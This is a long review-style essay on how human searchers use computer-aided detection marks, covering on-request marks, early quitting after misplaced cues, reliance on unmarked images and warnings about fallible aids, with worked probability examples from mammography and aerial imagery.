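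Kunar points out that this experiment compared on-request marks with no marks. On-request and always-visible marks were tested in separate experiments with different students, so the results can't show which leads to fewer misses or false alarms at low prevalence. People using on-request marks could find as many unmarked targets as people without marks and still find fewer targets overall than people whose marks are always visible.

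She compared them in 2022. Twenty participants each searched 1,000 mammograms with each kind of aid, and 100 of each 1,000 contained a mass. Sixty of those masses were marked, 20 had a mark elsewhere on the image and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the normal images also had a mark, so only about one mark in five was on a mass (60 of 305). In one condition, the marks appeared with the image, and in the other, participants could choose to see them afterwards.

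When they had a choice, participants asked for the marks on only 34 percent of trials, so the marks could do little to help them. If they asked equally often whether or not the image held a mass, they would have seen a correct mark for only about 20 percent of the masses (0.34 × 0.6). People probably ask more often about suspicious images, which would raise this figure, but they have no reason to ask when they have noticed nothing.

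Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, found that marks helped when they were always visible. They randomly assigned 50 students to five groups and had them search for a T among Ls spread over 13 layers, like the slices of a breast tomosynthesis scan. Students who always saw circles around likely targets, with or without a probability estimate, had a hit rate 39 percent higher on average than the other groups and answered 16.6 seconds sooner. Students who had to switch the circles on did no better than those without an aid, though with about ten students per group this comparison is fairly weak. The abstract gives no separate figures for targets that the aid missed, so the faster answers may have come with more misses on those targets.

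"On request" meant different things in these experiments. In the 2020 letter search, people first chose a region and then learned only about that region. In the layered displays, one action revealed all the circles, which could lead people to targets they had not noticed. An aid that responds only to the chosen region can correct a wrong judgement about it but cannot guide people to a place they have overlooked, so it should reduce recognition and decision errors more than search errors.

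### What people ask about, and what they never look at

Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, used eye tracking to test this kind of aid on a little over 40 non-experts. The images were computer-generated textures that resembled breast tissue, some with real clusters of tiny calcium specks inserted. Each participant searched 100 images without an aid and 100 with on-request marks, and 40 of each hundred contained a cluster. The simulated aid marked 36 of the 40 clusters and about two false locations per image. A coloured circle with a confidence score between 1 and 100 appeared only when a participant clicked on a marked place. Participants reported a cluster by placing a marker on it.

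| Measure | Without aid | With on-request marks | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 12.1 s | 13.4 s | 0.1 to 2.6 s longer |
| Coverage (radius 2.5°) | 65.1% | 66.0% | 1.4 points lower to 3.1 points higher |
| Clusters found | 67.3% | 65.7% | 7.3 points lower to 4.1 points higher |
| False alarms per image | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 fewer to 0.02 more |

None of the changes were statistically significant. The extra time is borderline, because its interval excludes zero but the test gives a p-value of 0.083. Fortunately, participants searched as much of the image with the aid as before. However, they found only about as many clusters, so the aid did not help them.

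The clicks help explain why the aid brought no benefit. The median participant asked about only 15 of the 36 marked clusters, although participants found about 26 on average, so many must have reported roughly ten clusters without consulting the aid. They probably felt sure about these, and the aid could not have improved those answers. Participants also could not ask about clusters they had not noticed. Du-Crow and colleagues accept that this may be why the aid did not help, because the textures have no anatomy to suggest where to look.

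By contrast, they cite clinical studies in which on-request marks improved radiologists' performance. In one, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50 percent. A radiologist knows where cancers tend to develop and may notice more of them before she is certain what they are. She would then be able to query the aid more usefully than a student searching a random texture.

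Participants usually reported the marked location after seeing a correct mark (93 percent of the time for the median participant), but they also did so after most false marks (71 percent). In an earlier experiment by the same group, where marks appeared without a request, participants acted on only 14 percent of the false ones. Yet false alarms rose in that experiment and not in this one. Du-Crow and colleagues think the main reason is that people saw far fewer false marks when they had to ask for them, about 10 compared with 48.

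That explanation may be incomplete. If the 14 percent refers to the marks that people looked at, they acted on about seven false marks in both the earlier experiment (0.14 × 48) and the new one (0.71 × 10). But in the new experiment, people had already suspected the places they clicked on and might have reported some of them without the aid. False marks that appear by themselves can also make people report places they would otherwise have ignored.

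The aid may also have prevented false alarms when it showed no mark. The median participant asked about more than 100 places that had no mark and then reported only about 1 percent of them. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that participants took the lack of a mark as reassurance that the place was normal. If so, on-request marks may still lead people to miss unmarked targets. A participant who noticed a cluster, clicked on it and saw no mark would have a reason to reject it, just as she might reject an unmarked letter in a display with marks. This experiment could not measure that effect, because each participant had only four unmarked clusters in 100 images. In the 2020 letter search, which was a simpler task, people did not miss more of the targets that the aid had failed to detect.

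### A score for the whole image

In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues gave 43 new participants the same on-request marks in both conditions. In one condition, a score from 1 to 10 below the image also indicated how likely the image was to contain a cluster. In each set, 28 of the 34 images with a score of 10 contained a cluster, compared with one of the seven images with a score of 1.

Participants adjusted their search to the score. Compared with participants who saw the same images without a score, they spent over 10 percent longer on images that scored above 5 and at least 5 percent less time on images that scored below 4. False alarms rose by more than a third on images that scored above 7. On images that scored 10, participants found 4.6 percentage points more clusters, but the difference was not reliable. Across all images, the score made searches about 1.9 seconds longer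 but did not significantly change coverage or the share of clusters found.

A high image score seems to have made participants more willing to report a cluster but not much better at finding one. The score indicated that the image probably contained a target, but not where it was. When participants judged a marked location, their answer depended almost entirely on that mark's confidence score. The image score had the most influence where the aid gave no local information.

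The shorter searches of low-scoring images are a more direct sign of the risk. Those images contained too few clusters to show whether participants missed more of them. If they did, an average over all images would hardly show it, because the same participants searched the high-scoring images for longer.

### Searching first and seeing the marks afterwards

Another option is to have people search without marks first and then always show the marks. In the United States, regulators require radiologists to read mammograms this way when they use CAD. Kunar tested it in a second experiment with rare masses. Participants missed fewer masses overall when the marks appeared after their own search than when the marks appeared with the image, without raising more false alarms.

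This order prevents the marks from drawing people's eyes away from other places during the first search. It also prevents people from skipping the marks, as participants did on two thirds of the trials when they had a choice. But people still know that the marks will come, so they may search less carefully at first because they expect the aid to catch what they miss.

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested for such an effect with an experiment modelled on breast screening. Non-experts searched each image first without marks and then again with them. According to Kunar's summary, participants covered a smaller share of the image in the first search than they did when they knew that no marks would follow.

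The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Kunar compared marks shown after a first search with marks shown from the start, while the 2019 experiment compared the first search with a search done without any aid. A person could search less thoroughly before the marks appear than she would with no aid, and still miss fewer targets than if the marks had been visible throughout.

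The shorter first search matters most for targets the aid doesn't mark. If the analyst skips a place in the first search, she can still look at it in the second if the aid marks it, but she will probably miss an unmarked target there unless she goes back to the places without marks. Whether she ends up doing better than she would without the aid then depends on how often she goes back and how many targets the aid misses.

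### Choosing which items to inspect

In all these experiments, people could answer without examining every item. In *Effects of cues on target search behavior*, Botzer and colleagues (2015) instead had participants act as quality inspectors and classify every item in a 5 by 5 grid as intact or faulty. In half of the blocks, participants judged the items by appearance alone. In the other half, they also saw imperfect cues that classed each item as intact or faulty.

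Participants made better decisions with the cues. Eye tracking showed that they mainly scanned the marked items and tended to look at them for longer. They also said the task took less effort when the cues were highly valid. The researchers conclude that people chose to concentrate on the suspected items, and that this choice determined how they scanned the grid, how much effort they put into each decision and how accurate they were.

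This differs from the view, which Kunar also discusses, that marks capture attention because they are conspicuous. If marks draw people's eyes involuntarily, making them less conspicuous might solve the problem. But if people look at marked items because they think it the best use of their time, the marks' appearance will matter less than how reliable people believe the marks are. Both effects may well occur together, and gaze records alone cannot separate them because the eyes go to the marked items in both cases.

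An inspector's choice to check only marked items can be reasonable. Suppose five of the 25 items are faulty, and the cues have the same hit and false-alarm rates as the marks in the 2012 letter search. On average, the cues will mark about four of the faulty items and two of the intact ones. The inspector can check these six and accept the other 19 without looking closely, which saves about three quarters of the work but misses one or two of the five faults. To find those, she would have to examine all 19 unmarked items, only 6.5 percent of which are faulty.

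A cue that only marks an item or leaves it unmarked does not help the inspector choose among those 19. Botzer and colleagues therefore suggest cues based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a given signal from a faulty item divided by its probability from an intact one. In the example, the ratio is 0.75/0.10, or 7.5, for a marked item and 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28, for an unmarked one. The inspector multiplies the odds of a fault before the cue by this ratio to get the odds after it. One item in five is faulty, so the odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. A mark raises them to about 1.9, which is a 65 percent chance of a fault.

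This system gives every unmarked item the same ratio, 0.28, even any that scored just below the threshold for a mark. A cue that showed each item's own ratio might show 2 for one unmarked item and 0.05 for another. The first would have a 33 percent chance of being faulty and the second about a 1 percent chance, so the inspector would know which one to look at next.

Du-Crow and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment that supports graded marks. Non-experts searching for clusters of dots in a specific colour had higher sensitivity when the colour of each outline showed how likely it was to surround a target than when all the marks looked the same. In *Suspicious minds*, which used graded confidence scores, people were also more likely to report a place when its score was higher. But they did this for false marks as well as correct ones, and the software's confidence in a false mark was assigned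 at random. A graded cue can help people choose where to look only if its values are accurate, and a target given a very low value could be even easier to overlook than one with no mark.

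## An experiment on false marks and earlier target-absent answers

In the 2012 letter searches, marks made people miss many more of the unmarked Ts, but people spent as long on each display as they did without marks. Marks could also do harm by making people stop searching sooner. The first evidence for this came from experiments in which the conspicuous item was unrelated to the target.

### A red bar that is never the target

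Moher (2020), in *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search*, had people look for a vertical blue bar among tilted blue ones. In a random half of the displays, one of the tilted bars was red, was larger than the rest, and appeared a tenth of a second late. An item like this usually slows people down when every display contains a target, because it draws attention first. But in the first experiment, with 200 participants, "absent" answers were faster with the red bar (1,380 milliseconds) than without it (1,451), and misses rose from 8.8 to 12.6 percent. Moher concluded that the red bar made people quit early. The effect also appeared when only a fifth of the displays had a target, and with different stimuli.

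Most later experiments that stayed close to this design found the same effect. Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) note in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* that it disappeared when the red bar was as small as the others, or when only 10 percent of displays had a red bar, although its rarity should have made it more striking. Lawrence, Paas and colleagues (2023) showed in *Delayed onsets are not necessary for generating distractor quitting thresholds effects* that the effect does not depend on the delayed appearance.

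Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, repeated the task with an eye tracker and analysed data from 40 people. People avoided the red bar from the second fixation on, although the researchers had expected it to attract the eyes. In displays without a target, people fixated the red bar on 16 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent for a randomly chosen ordinary bar when there was no red bar. Coverage, measured with discs 2.1° across, was 6.5 percent lower with the red bar.

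Much of this apparent early quitting may be harmless. People made 0.28 fewer fixations on bars when one was red, which is about the difference between 46 and 16 percent. They may have just skipped the red bar because it could not be the target. They also made slightly fewer fixations in the gaps between bars, where they might have seen several bars at once. With a red bar present, people missed more of both the targets they had fixated and those they had not, so unsearched areas cannot explain all the harm. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that ignoring the red bar uses up working memory, leaving less for guiding the eyes and judging the other bars.

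Becker and colleagues doubt that the quitting threshold changes at all. In their experiments, people answered "absent" later when the red bar was vertical, like the blue target, than when there was no red bar. In one of the two experiments, they also missed fewer targets. Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target turns early quitting*, also report later answers when the distractor and target share a feature. These results would be unexpected if any conspicuous item lowered the threshold.

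Becker and colleagues propose that evidence builds up towards either "present" or "absent", and that a conspicuous item gives it an early push towards the answer the item resembles. In their simulation, the "absent" boundary is 100 units from the start, and evidence moves towards it by an average of two units every 25 milliseconds while the person looks at non-targets. Reaching the boundary takes 1.25 seconds on average. A push of six units would shorten this by 75 milliseconds, about as much as the red bar did in Moher's first experiment. The person would still need the same total evidence to answer "absent", but some of it would come from the red bar.

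### Marks of different reliability

Unlike the red bar, a detection mark is often on the target. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether false marks also make people quit early. They analysed data from 163 people, nearly all recruited online. Each display had 12 letters on a noisy background that resembled breast tissue, and a third contained a T among Ls. People had up to 20 seconds to answer.

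The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group never saw marks. In the other two, a red circle surrounded one letter in every display that had a T and in half of the displays that did not. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75 percent of the time for the reliable-marks group and 25 percent of the time for the unreliable-marks group. The instructions said only that the circles sometimes marked the target, so people had to judge the marks from experience. They searched 50 practice displays with feedback, then 300 displays without feedback.

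| Measure | Reliable marks | Unreliable marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ts found | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| Ts found when the mark was on the T | 89% | 84% | – |
| Ts found when the mark was on an L | 42% | 62% | – |
| Time to answer "absent", displays with a mark | 3.28 s | 4.51 s | 4.45 s (same displays, no mark) |
| Time to answer "absent", displays without a mark | 3.53 s | 4.43 s | 4.38 s |

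Reliable marks helped overall. Of every 100 Ts, 75 were marked, and people found about 20 more of these than the group without marks would have. They found about five fewer of the 25 unmarked Ts. Their d' was higher, 2.87 compared with 2.12. But when the mark was on an L, they found 42 percent of the Ts, compared with 63 percent for people without marks, and they answered "absent" more than a second sooner.

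Unreliable marks caused neither of these problems, although people did use them, finding a marked T in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for people without marks. Looking at a bright circle early is therefore not enough to make people quit early. This seems to conflict with the red-bar experiments, in which people quit early even though the conspicuous item was never the target. Moher and colleagues point out that checking a circled letter first is sensible even when circles are often wrong, whereas the red bar presumably drew attention against people's wishes. The thin circle may also have been less conspicuous than the red bar.

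A misplaced mark lowered performance by 21 percentage points, close to the 25 points in the 2012 experiment, where search times did not change. Moher and colleagues note that some displays in that experiment had several marks, which makes the two experiments hard to compare. Checking several marks takes time, which could hide a shorter search of the remaining letters.

### A general change and a smaller one

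People with reliable marks also answered "absent" about 0.85 seconds sooner than the group without marks when the display had no circle. Moher and colleagues infer that people who learn that marks are usually accurate seem to lower their quitting threshold for the whole session, and that a mark on the wrong letter makes them stop another 250 milliseconds sooner on that display. The group with unreliable marks showed no reliable difference between displays with and without a mark.

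The 250 milliseconds may be an underestimate, because in the two groups with marks, displays without a mark never contained a T, and anyone who noticed this could have answered faster on them. But the extra drop may depend on how common targets are. According to Moher and colleagues, Russell and Kunar found in 2012 that people answered sooner when no mark appeared than when one was on a non-target. Most of Russell and Kunar's data came from searches in which only 2 percent of displays had a target.

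The larger, general change might not require people to trust the marks. In Becker's 2022 experiment, when the time people took to find targets changed, the time they took to answer "absent" without feedback changed by about a third as much. With reliable marks, people took about 1.8 seconds to find a T, averaged over all the marked and unmarked Ts they found, compared with 3.3 seconds without marks. A third of that difference is half a second, more than half of the 0.85-second change. With unreliable marks, the average was about 3.2 seconds, and "absent" times also hardly changed. This is a rough calculation from group averages. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could make marked Ts slower to identify while keeping the marks equally reliable.

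Moher and colleagues recorded no eye movements, so they could only infer from the faster answers and extra misses that people searched less of the display. The display had 12 letters, and at three fixations per second, people could make about ten fixations in 3.3 seconds and about 13 in 4.4 seconds. They might have skipped a few letters or looked at all of them more briefly.

People probably do not avoid marks the way they avoided the red bar. *Investigating Distractor-induced Effects in Visual Search Utilizing Eye-Tracking* (Shaikh, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, included an experiment in which the red bar was sometimes the target. When it was not, 29 percent of people's first two eye movements still went to it, compared with 16 percent to an ordinary comparison bar. People missed more targets with the red bar, but their "absent" answers were not reliably faster. The experiment had data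 from only nine people, so it could easily have failed to detect a small change in response time.

### Was it reasonable to stop early?

When marks are reliable and the circled letter turns out to be an L, the chance that a T is among the other letters is 20 percent. In 300 such displays, 25 have a circle on an L and a T elsewhere, and 100 have a circle on an L and no T, which gives 25 in 125. With unreliable marks, the chance is 75 in 175, or 43 percent. For people without marks, the chance of a T is 33 percent before they search.

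Moher and colleagues give the chances as 12.5 and 37.5 percent, which are the same 25 and 75 displays as shares of all 200 displays with a mark. That total includes displays in which the circle was on the T, and someone who has seen that the circled letter is an L can rule those displays out. The difference matters because the recalculated 43 percent is well above the 33 percent that people without marks faced. Compared with those people, someone has reason to search less after a misplaced reliable mark and more after a misplaced unreliable one.

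The chance that a target remains after an unsuccessful search is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc), which can be used to check how well people's stopping matched these chances. Here p is the chance of a T before the person searches the other letters, and c is the chance that her search would find a T if one were there, estimated by the share of Ts found.

| Measure | Reliable mark on an L | Unreliable mark on an L | No marks |
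|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a T among the other letters (all letters if no marks) | 20% | 43% | 33% |
| Share of those Ts found | 42% | 62% | 63% |
| Chance that a T remains when the search finds nothing | 13% | 22% | 16% |

People with reliable marks were at least as justified in answering "absent" as people without marks. They could have stopped even earlier, with a 26 percent chance of finding a T, and still been as sure as the group without marks. People with unreliable marks would have needed a 75 percent chance to be that sure, so by this standard they stopped too soon, although they did not stop earlier than people without marks.

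The standard measures only how often an "absent" answer is right. The reliable group still missed 58 percent of the unmarked Ts. Moher and colleagues argue that searching thoroughly after a misplaced mark would have had little downside for these people except the extra time. But finding each additional T this way would have taken longer with reliable marks than with unreliable ones.

People's estimates of the chances differed reliably between the groups, so they had noticed something about the marks, but the estimates are weak evidence that anyone followed the calculation. Moher and colleagues describe the question in two ways. In one, people estimated how likely a T was elsewhere if the mark was on a non-target. Their average answers were 23 percent with reliable marks and 37 percent with unreliable ones, fairly close to the recalculated 20 and 43 percent, which suggests they had some idea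 of the chances. In the account of the method, however, people estimated how often a target was present when there was a mark, and the correct answer to that question is 50 percent in both groups.

### Eyes that stay with the marks

*Optimality and flexibility in utilizing predictive spatial cues during visual search* (Mack, 2014), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Miguel Eckstein, provides gaze data on marks that are usually right. Six people had one second to find a letter in a noisy image and say which of five letters it was. The letter was inside one of four coloured circles on 80 percent of trials and outside them on the rest, and people knew how likely each colour was to contain it. For comparison, the same people searched images without circles in which the letter's position followed the same probabilities.

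The circles helped when the letter was faintest, but at the three highest of five contrasts people did better without them. The harm occurred mainly when the letter was outside the circles. Even at the highest contrast, people fixated such letters on only 83 percent of trials, compared with about 95 percent without circles. When they fixated one, their first look at it was 15 to 30 percent shorter.

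The circles could have done this just by being conspicuous. Mack therefore tested four other people with circles that gave no information about the letter's position, and told them so. Performance fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points, so most of the harm came from how people used the information.

Mack also simulated a searcher whose vision, like a human's, is less sharp away from the point of gaze, and who always looks at the most likely place for the letter. The circles helped this searcher at every contrast. When the letter was outside the circles, the simulated searcher sent more of its first eye movements to the circles than people did, but people sent more of their third and fourth there. People apparently kept checking circles after looking elsewhere would have been more useful. They also fixated letters inside the circles less often than the simulated searcher did, so too much attention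 to the circles is not the whole explanation.

Every image contained a letter, and the display time was fixed, so the experiment could not measure when people decide to quit. It shows that marks can reduce the attention people give to an unmarked target without shortening the search. This could explain some of the misses in the 2024 experiment.

### Other ways to present the marks

Moher's laboratory has since tried to keep the benefit of marks while avoiding early quitting. In a short student report, *How does user control over cue presentation and removal influence the early quitting effect* (2024), Mbithi, Payne and Moher gave some people control over the circle. One group pressed a key to make it appear, and another pressed a key to remove it. A third group saw it from the start, and a fourth had no circles.

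| Group | Ts found when the circle was on an L | Time to answer "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Circle appears on a key press | 43% | 2.5 s |
| Circle disappears on a key press | 42% | 2.6 s |
| Circle visible from the start | 48% | 2.8 s |
| No circles | 70% | 4.1 s |

The students quit early, as people did in the 2024 experiment, and control over the circle did not help. On-request marks did not increase misses in Drew's 2020 letter search, where they covered only a region people had already picked. In the student experiment, pressing the key circled a letter the students had not asked about, so the circle could influence the search in the same way as an automatic mark.

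In *Early quitting in visual search*, a conference abstract, Mbithi, Warren and colleagues (2025) replaced the circle with a red cross that appeared at one letter's location for half a second before the display. When the cue was wrong, people found 56 percent of the Ts with the cross, 50 percent with the circle and 66 percent without a cue. When the cue was right, they found 72 percent with the cross and 92 percent with the circle. If three quarters of the cues were right, as with the reliable marks in 2024, people would find about 82 percent of all Ts with the circle and 68 percent with the cross. The cross would therefore prevent a few misses when the cue was wrong but lose most of the cue's overall benefit. "Absent" searches took about as long with both cues.

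Moher and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Kunar and Watson in which telling people to ignore the marks reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, though some over-reliance remained. The result shows that people can partly control how much a mark affects them, although it would make little sense to provide an aid and tell people to ignore it.

Another approach is to make quitting take more effort. The conference abstract *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search* describes an experiment without marks in which people had to press a key three times to answer "absent". They missed fewer targets and took longer on displays without a target. The forced delays in simulated baggage searches had slowed people down without improving accuracy, so the extra key presses may have made people search longer instead of just answering later. They may also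 have made people more willing to answer "present", which took only one press. If so, false alarms should have risen too.

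## Search when the aid marks nothing

In the 2024 experiment with reliable circles, people answered "absent" sooner even on displays that had no circle. An accurate aid leaves most images unmarked when targets are rare, so unmarked images may be more common in practice than misplaced marks. If the software draws no boxes on the analyst's next aerial image, she learns something about the image as a whole but nothing about any particular place in it, and she still has to decide how much of it to search.

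### How much an unmarked image tells the searcher

Suppose 10 percent of the images contain a vehicle, and the aid marks 90 percent of those images and 20 percent of the empty ones. Among 1,000 images, the marks and vehicles would then look like this:

| Aid's response | Images | Images with a vehicle | Chance of a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 270 | 90 | 33% |
| No mark | 730 | 10 | 1.4% |

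If an analyst without the aid searches 80 percent of an image, would see any vehicle in that part, and finds none, the formula for the remaining chance gives a 2.2 percent chance that she has missed one. An image that the aid leaves unmarked is less likely than that to hold a vehicle even before she looks at it. If she always stops once the chance has fallen to 2.2 percent, she will not search the unmarked images at all, and she will miss all ten vehicles in them.

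This does not depend on how common vehicles are. If she expresses the chance of a vehicle as odds, an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds by 1 − c, where c is the probability that the search would have found a vehicle. Silence multiplies them by (1 − H) / (1 − F), where H and F are the shares of images with and without a vehicle that the aid marks. A silent aid is therefore worth as much as an unsuccessful search with

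c = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For this aid, c is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5 percent. An analyst satisfied with a search that finds 80 percent of vehicles therefore has no reason to search the images it leaves unmarked, whether vehicles appear in half of all images or one in a thousand. For a weaker aid that marks 75 percent of the images with vehicles and 10 percent of the others, c is 72 percent. When that aid marks nothing, she needs only a 28 percent chance of finding a vehicle herself to be as sure the image is empty as she would be after an 80 percent search without the aid.

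If she always stops searching when the chance that she has missed a vehicle falls to the same level, she won't necessarily miss more vehicles overall, because she also searches the marked images harder. To lower that chance from 33 to 2.2 percent in a marked image, she has to search thoroughly enough to have a 96 percent chance of finding any vehicle there.

| How the analyst searches | Images searched | Vehicles found |
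|---|---|---|
| Every image at 80%, no aid | 1,000 | 80 |
| Only marked images, at 80% | 270 | 72 |
| Only marked images, at 96% | 270 | 86 |
| Marked images at 96%, unmarked at 80% | 1,000 | 94 |

With the 96 percent search, she finds six more vehicles than she would without the aid and looks at about a quarter of the images. If she also searched the unmarked images, she could find up to eight of the ten vehicles the aid missed, but she would have to search about 91 unmarked images for each one, compared with 12 or 13 images per vehicle without an aid.

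The search effort needed to find a target the aid missed grows quickly as targets become rarer. About 0.86 percent of mammograms screened in the UK show a cancer, according to an estimate in Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. With the same aid, about one unmarked case in 920 would contain a cancer, and a reader who finds 80 percent of cancers would have to search about 1,150 unmarked cases to find one. Whether this search is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed cancer is, which a rule based only on the remaining chance of a cancer ignores.

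### The targets that an aid misses

People would find eight of the ten unmarked vehicles if those were as easy to see as the ones the aid marked, but software probably misses many of the same faint targets that people miss.

*Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* shows how often such software can miss lesions in chest X-rays. The software found 42 of 45 distinct lesions but only 10 of 20 obscure ones. Of the 13 lesions it missed, 12 were found by at least one human reader. But the counts imply that 12 doctors read the images, and in a group that large, someone will usually find even a lesion that most of them miss.

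The counts also allow a rough estimate of how often a single doctor found what the software missed. Without the software, the doctors missed 219 of their 780 chances to find a lesion. For 117 of these misses, the paper examines whether the doctors accepted the software's finding, so the software had presumably marked those lesions. The other 102 misses would then come from the 13 lesions it did not mark, which the doctors had 156 chances to find. If so, doctors reading without the software found about 81 percent of the lesions it marked and 35 percent of the ones it missed.

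If the same held for the analyst, her search of the 730 unmarked images would recover three or four vehicles instead of eight, and she would search about 200 images for each vehicle she found. The absence of a mark is also weaker evidence that an image is empty when vehicles are hard to see. In a wooded landscape where the aid finds only half of the vehicles, an unmarked image has about a 6 percent chance of containing one, even though the average over all landscapes may be 1.4 percent.

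### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for relaxing when there is none, a distinction Joachim Meyer introduced in 2001 in work on warnings. The analyst complies when she checks a box or reports the vehicle in it, and she relies on the aid when she shortens her search because there are no boxes.

In the example, a mark is right a third of the time, and the aid is right 98.6 percent of the time when it marks nothing. How much she should comply with marks depends on the first figure, and how much she should rely on the aid when there are none depends on the second. She could therefore reasonably distrust every mark and still trust the aid when it marks nothing.

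Dixon and Wickens (2006) applied the distinction to simulated drone missions and linked compliance mainly to an aid's false alarms and reliance mainly to its misses. Compliance and reliance may not be fully separate, because the formula for silence also depends on false alarms. If the aid in the example marked half of the empty images instead of a fifth, its silence would be only as informative as a search that finds 80 percent of vehicles. The chance of a vehicle in an unmarked image would rise from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, even though the aid would miss no more vehicles.

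People may also dislike false alarms more than misses. Rice and McCarley (2011) had people screen simulated baggage X-rays with an aid that showed its result as a text message, so that its misses were as easy to notice as its false alarms. An aid that tended to raise false alarms still impaired their performance more than an equally accurate one that tended to miss targets.

Outside the laboratory, an aid's misses are much harder to notice. If the analyst checks all the boxes in the 1,000 images, she will see that the 180 on empty images are wrong. She will discover a miss only if she searches an unmarked image and finds the vehicle herself, which can happen at most eight times. If she has stopped searching unmarked images, she will discover none, and her experience will make her comply less and less with the boxes but give her no reason to rely less on their absence.

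Radiologists seem to comply little with automated marks. PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015), a summary of a study of mammogram software, reports that they ignored more than two thirds of the software's marks. This does not measure how much they relied on the software when it marked nothing.

Recall decisions in screening, where a reader asks a woman to return for further tests, are also hard to interpret. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a reader used software marks to re-read mammograms that others had already read. The set contained 315 cancers and 861 normal cases, and 64 percent of all cases had at least one mark. Readers were more likely to recall marked cases, among both the cancers and the normal cases. They may have relied on the absence of marks in the unmarked cases, complied with the marks in the others, or both.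 They may also have done neither, because readers may find the same tissue suspicious as the software does.

### Rare cancers without a mark

Moher and colleagues report that in Russell and Kunar's (2012) rare-target letter searches, people answered "absent" sooner when nothing was marked than when an L was marked. Kunar and colleagues note that people also missed unmarked Ts more often than marked ones. The missing mark may have made people stop sooner, but a marked L also gave them an extra letter to check. The comparison therefore cannot show whether people searched unmarked displays for less time than they would have without an aid.

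Kunar and colleagues studied the same question in mammograms in 2017. They pasted cancers into normal images from a public database and trained people without medical experience to find them. In the first two experiments, participants looked for a single cancer with a spiky outline. In the other three, they looked for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign, which is closer to a radiologist's task.

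The researchers wanted to test for over-reliance on the aid. Earlier studies had suggested that marks might make radiologists detect fewer cancers in unmarked areas. One of these, by Zheng and others in 2004, had few readers and a high proportion of cancers, so it provided little evidence about screening.

Kunar reports that correct marks reduced misses, but that misses rose sharply when the mark was in the wrong place and when there was no mark. The increase on unmarked images matters most here, because there was no mark to draw the eyes away from the cancer.

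The aid also seems to have affected people's judgement after they had found a mass. In the experiments with several kinds of mass, people were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the mark, and they raised more false alarms when the mark was wrong. But the aid also helped in these experiments, because the usual increase in misses with rare targets disappeared when people had it.

### Silence compared with a mark in the wrong place

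A misplaced mark and a missing one lower the chance of a cancer by different amounts. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, 60 percent of the images with a cancer had a mark on it, 20 percent had a mark elsewhere and 20 percent had none. A quarter of the images without a cancer also had a mark. These shares give the following chances:

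| What the person knows | Chance of a cancer at 50% prevalence | Chance of a cancer at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10% |
| The image has no mark | 21% | 2.9% |
| The image has a mark, but not on a cancer | 44% | 8.2% |

Search coverage was 73 percent when this aid marked nothing, but only 20 percent when it marked the wrong place. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, which also included benign masses, people missed the most cancers when the mark was in the wrong place. If they had missed unmarked cancers only because they had worked out that a cancer was unlikely, they should have missed more on images without a mark. A misplaced mark must therefore do some additional harm, perhaps by taking up time or attention.

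In all three experiments, people were worse at telling cancers from normal tissue (d') with a misplaced mark than with no mark. In the second, they required the most evidence before reporting a cancer when there was no mark. These results suggest that the absence of a mark may mainly affect the criterion, while a misplaced mark may mainly affect sensitivity. Everyone in these experiments had the aid, so the results do not show how people would have searched the same images without it.

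An experiment without marks supports the idea that expectation alone can change a search. In *Probability cueing influences miss rate and decision criterion in visual searches*, Ishibashi and Kita (2014) used cues about how likely a target was, which changed people's miss rate, their decision criterion and the time they took to answer "absent". An aid that marks nothing gives similar information, but people have to work out for themselves how much the lack of marks lowers the chance of a target.

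### Warnings about the aid

Telling people that an aid makes mistakes may help if they rely on it too much. Kunar and Watson tested this in three experiments with 40 people each. In each experiment, half the participants read about the benefits of the marks and half read about their drawbacks.

In the first experiment, a one-sentence warning that the marks were likely to make people miss a cancer if they used them incorrectly had no effect. In the second, the instructions said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them. This stronger warning reduced misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, and people still found as many of the correctly marked cancers.

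The strong warning did not reliably change how many cancers people missed on images without a mark. One reason may be that it concerned only the marks. People who have learned to distrust red boxes can ignore them, but that doesn't help when an image has no box. The warning addressed compliance with the aid's marks. To address reliance on the aid when it marks nothing, a warning would have to say that the aid sometimes leaves a cancer unmarked. The experiment also had only 20 people in each group, so it could have failed to detect a modest improvement.

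In the third experiment, only 10 percent of the images contained a cancer, which is closer to the rate among screened women but still more than ten times as high. The strong warning again reduced false alarms but not misses.

The warned group in the second experiment did not search for longer. They averaged 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 seconds for those who had read about the benefits, although the limit was 10 seconds. At three fixations a second, 1.6 seconds allows about five fixations. The images measured about 11° by 19°, so discs with a radius of 2.5° around each fixation would cover less than half of the image even if they never overlapped. People apparently had time to search much more thoroughly, with or without marks.

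### Expecting the aid later

If an aid shows its marks only after a first search, whether it marks a particular image can't affect that search. In Kunar's 2022 comparison, people missed fewer masses overall when the marks came afterwards, but that result doesn't separate images with no marks from those with correct or misplaced marks.

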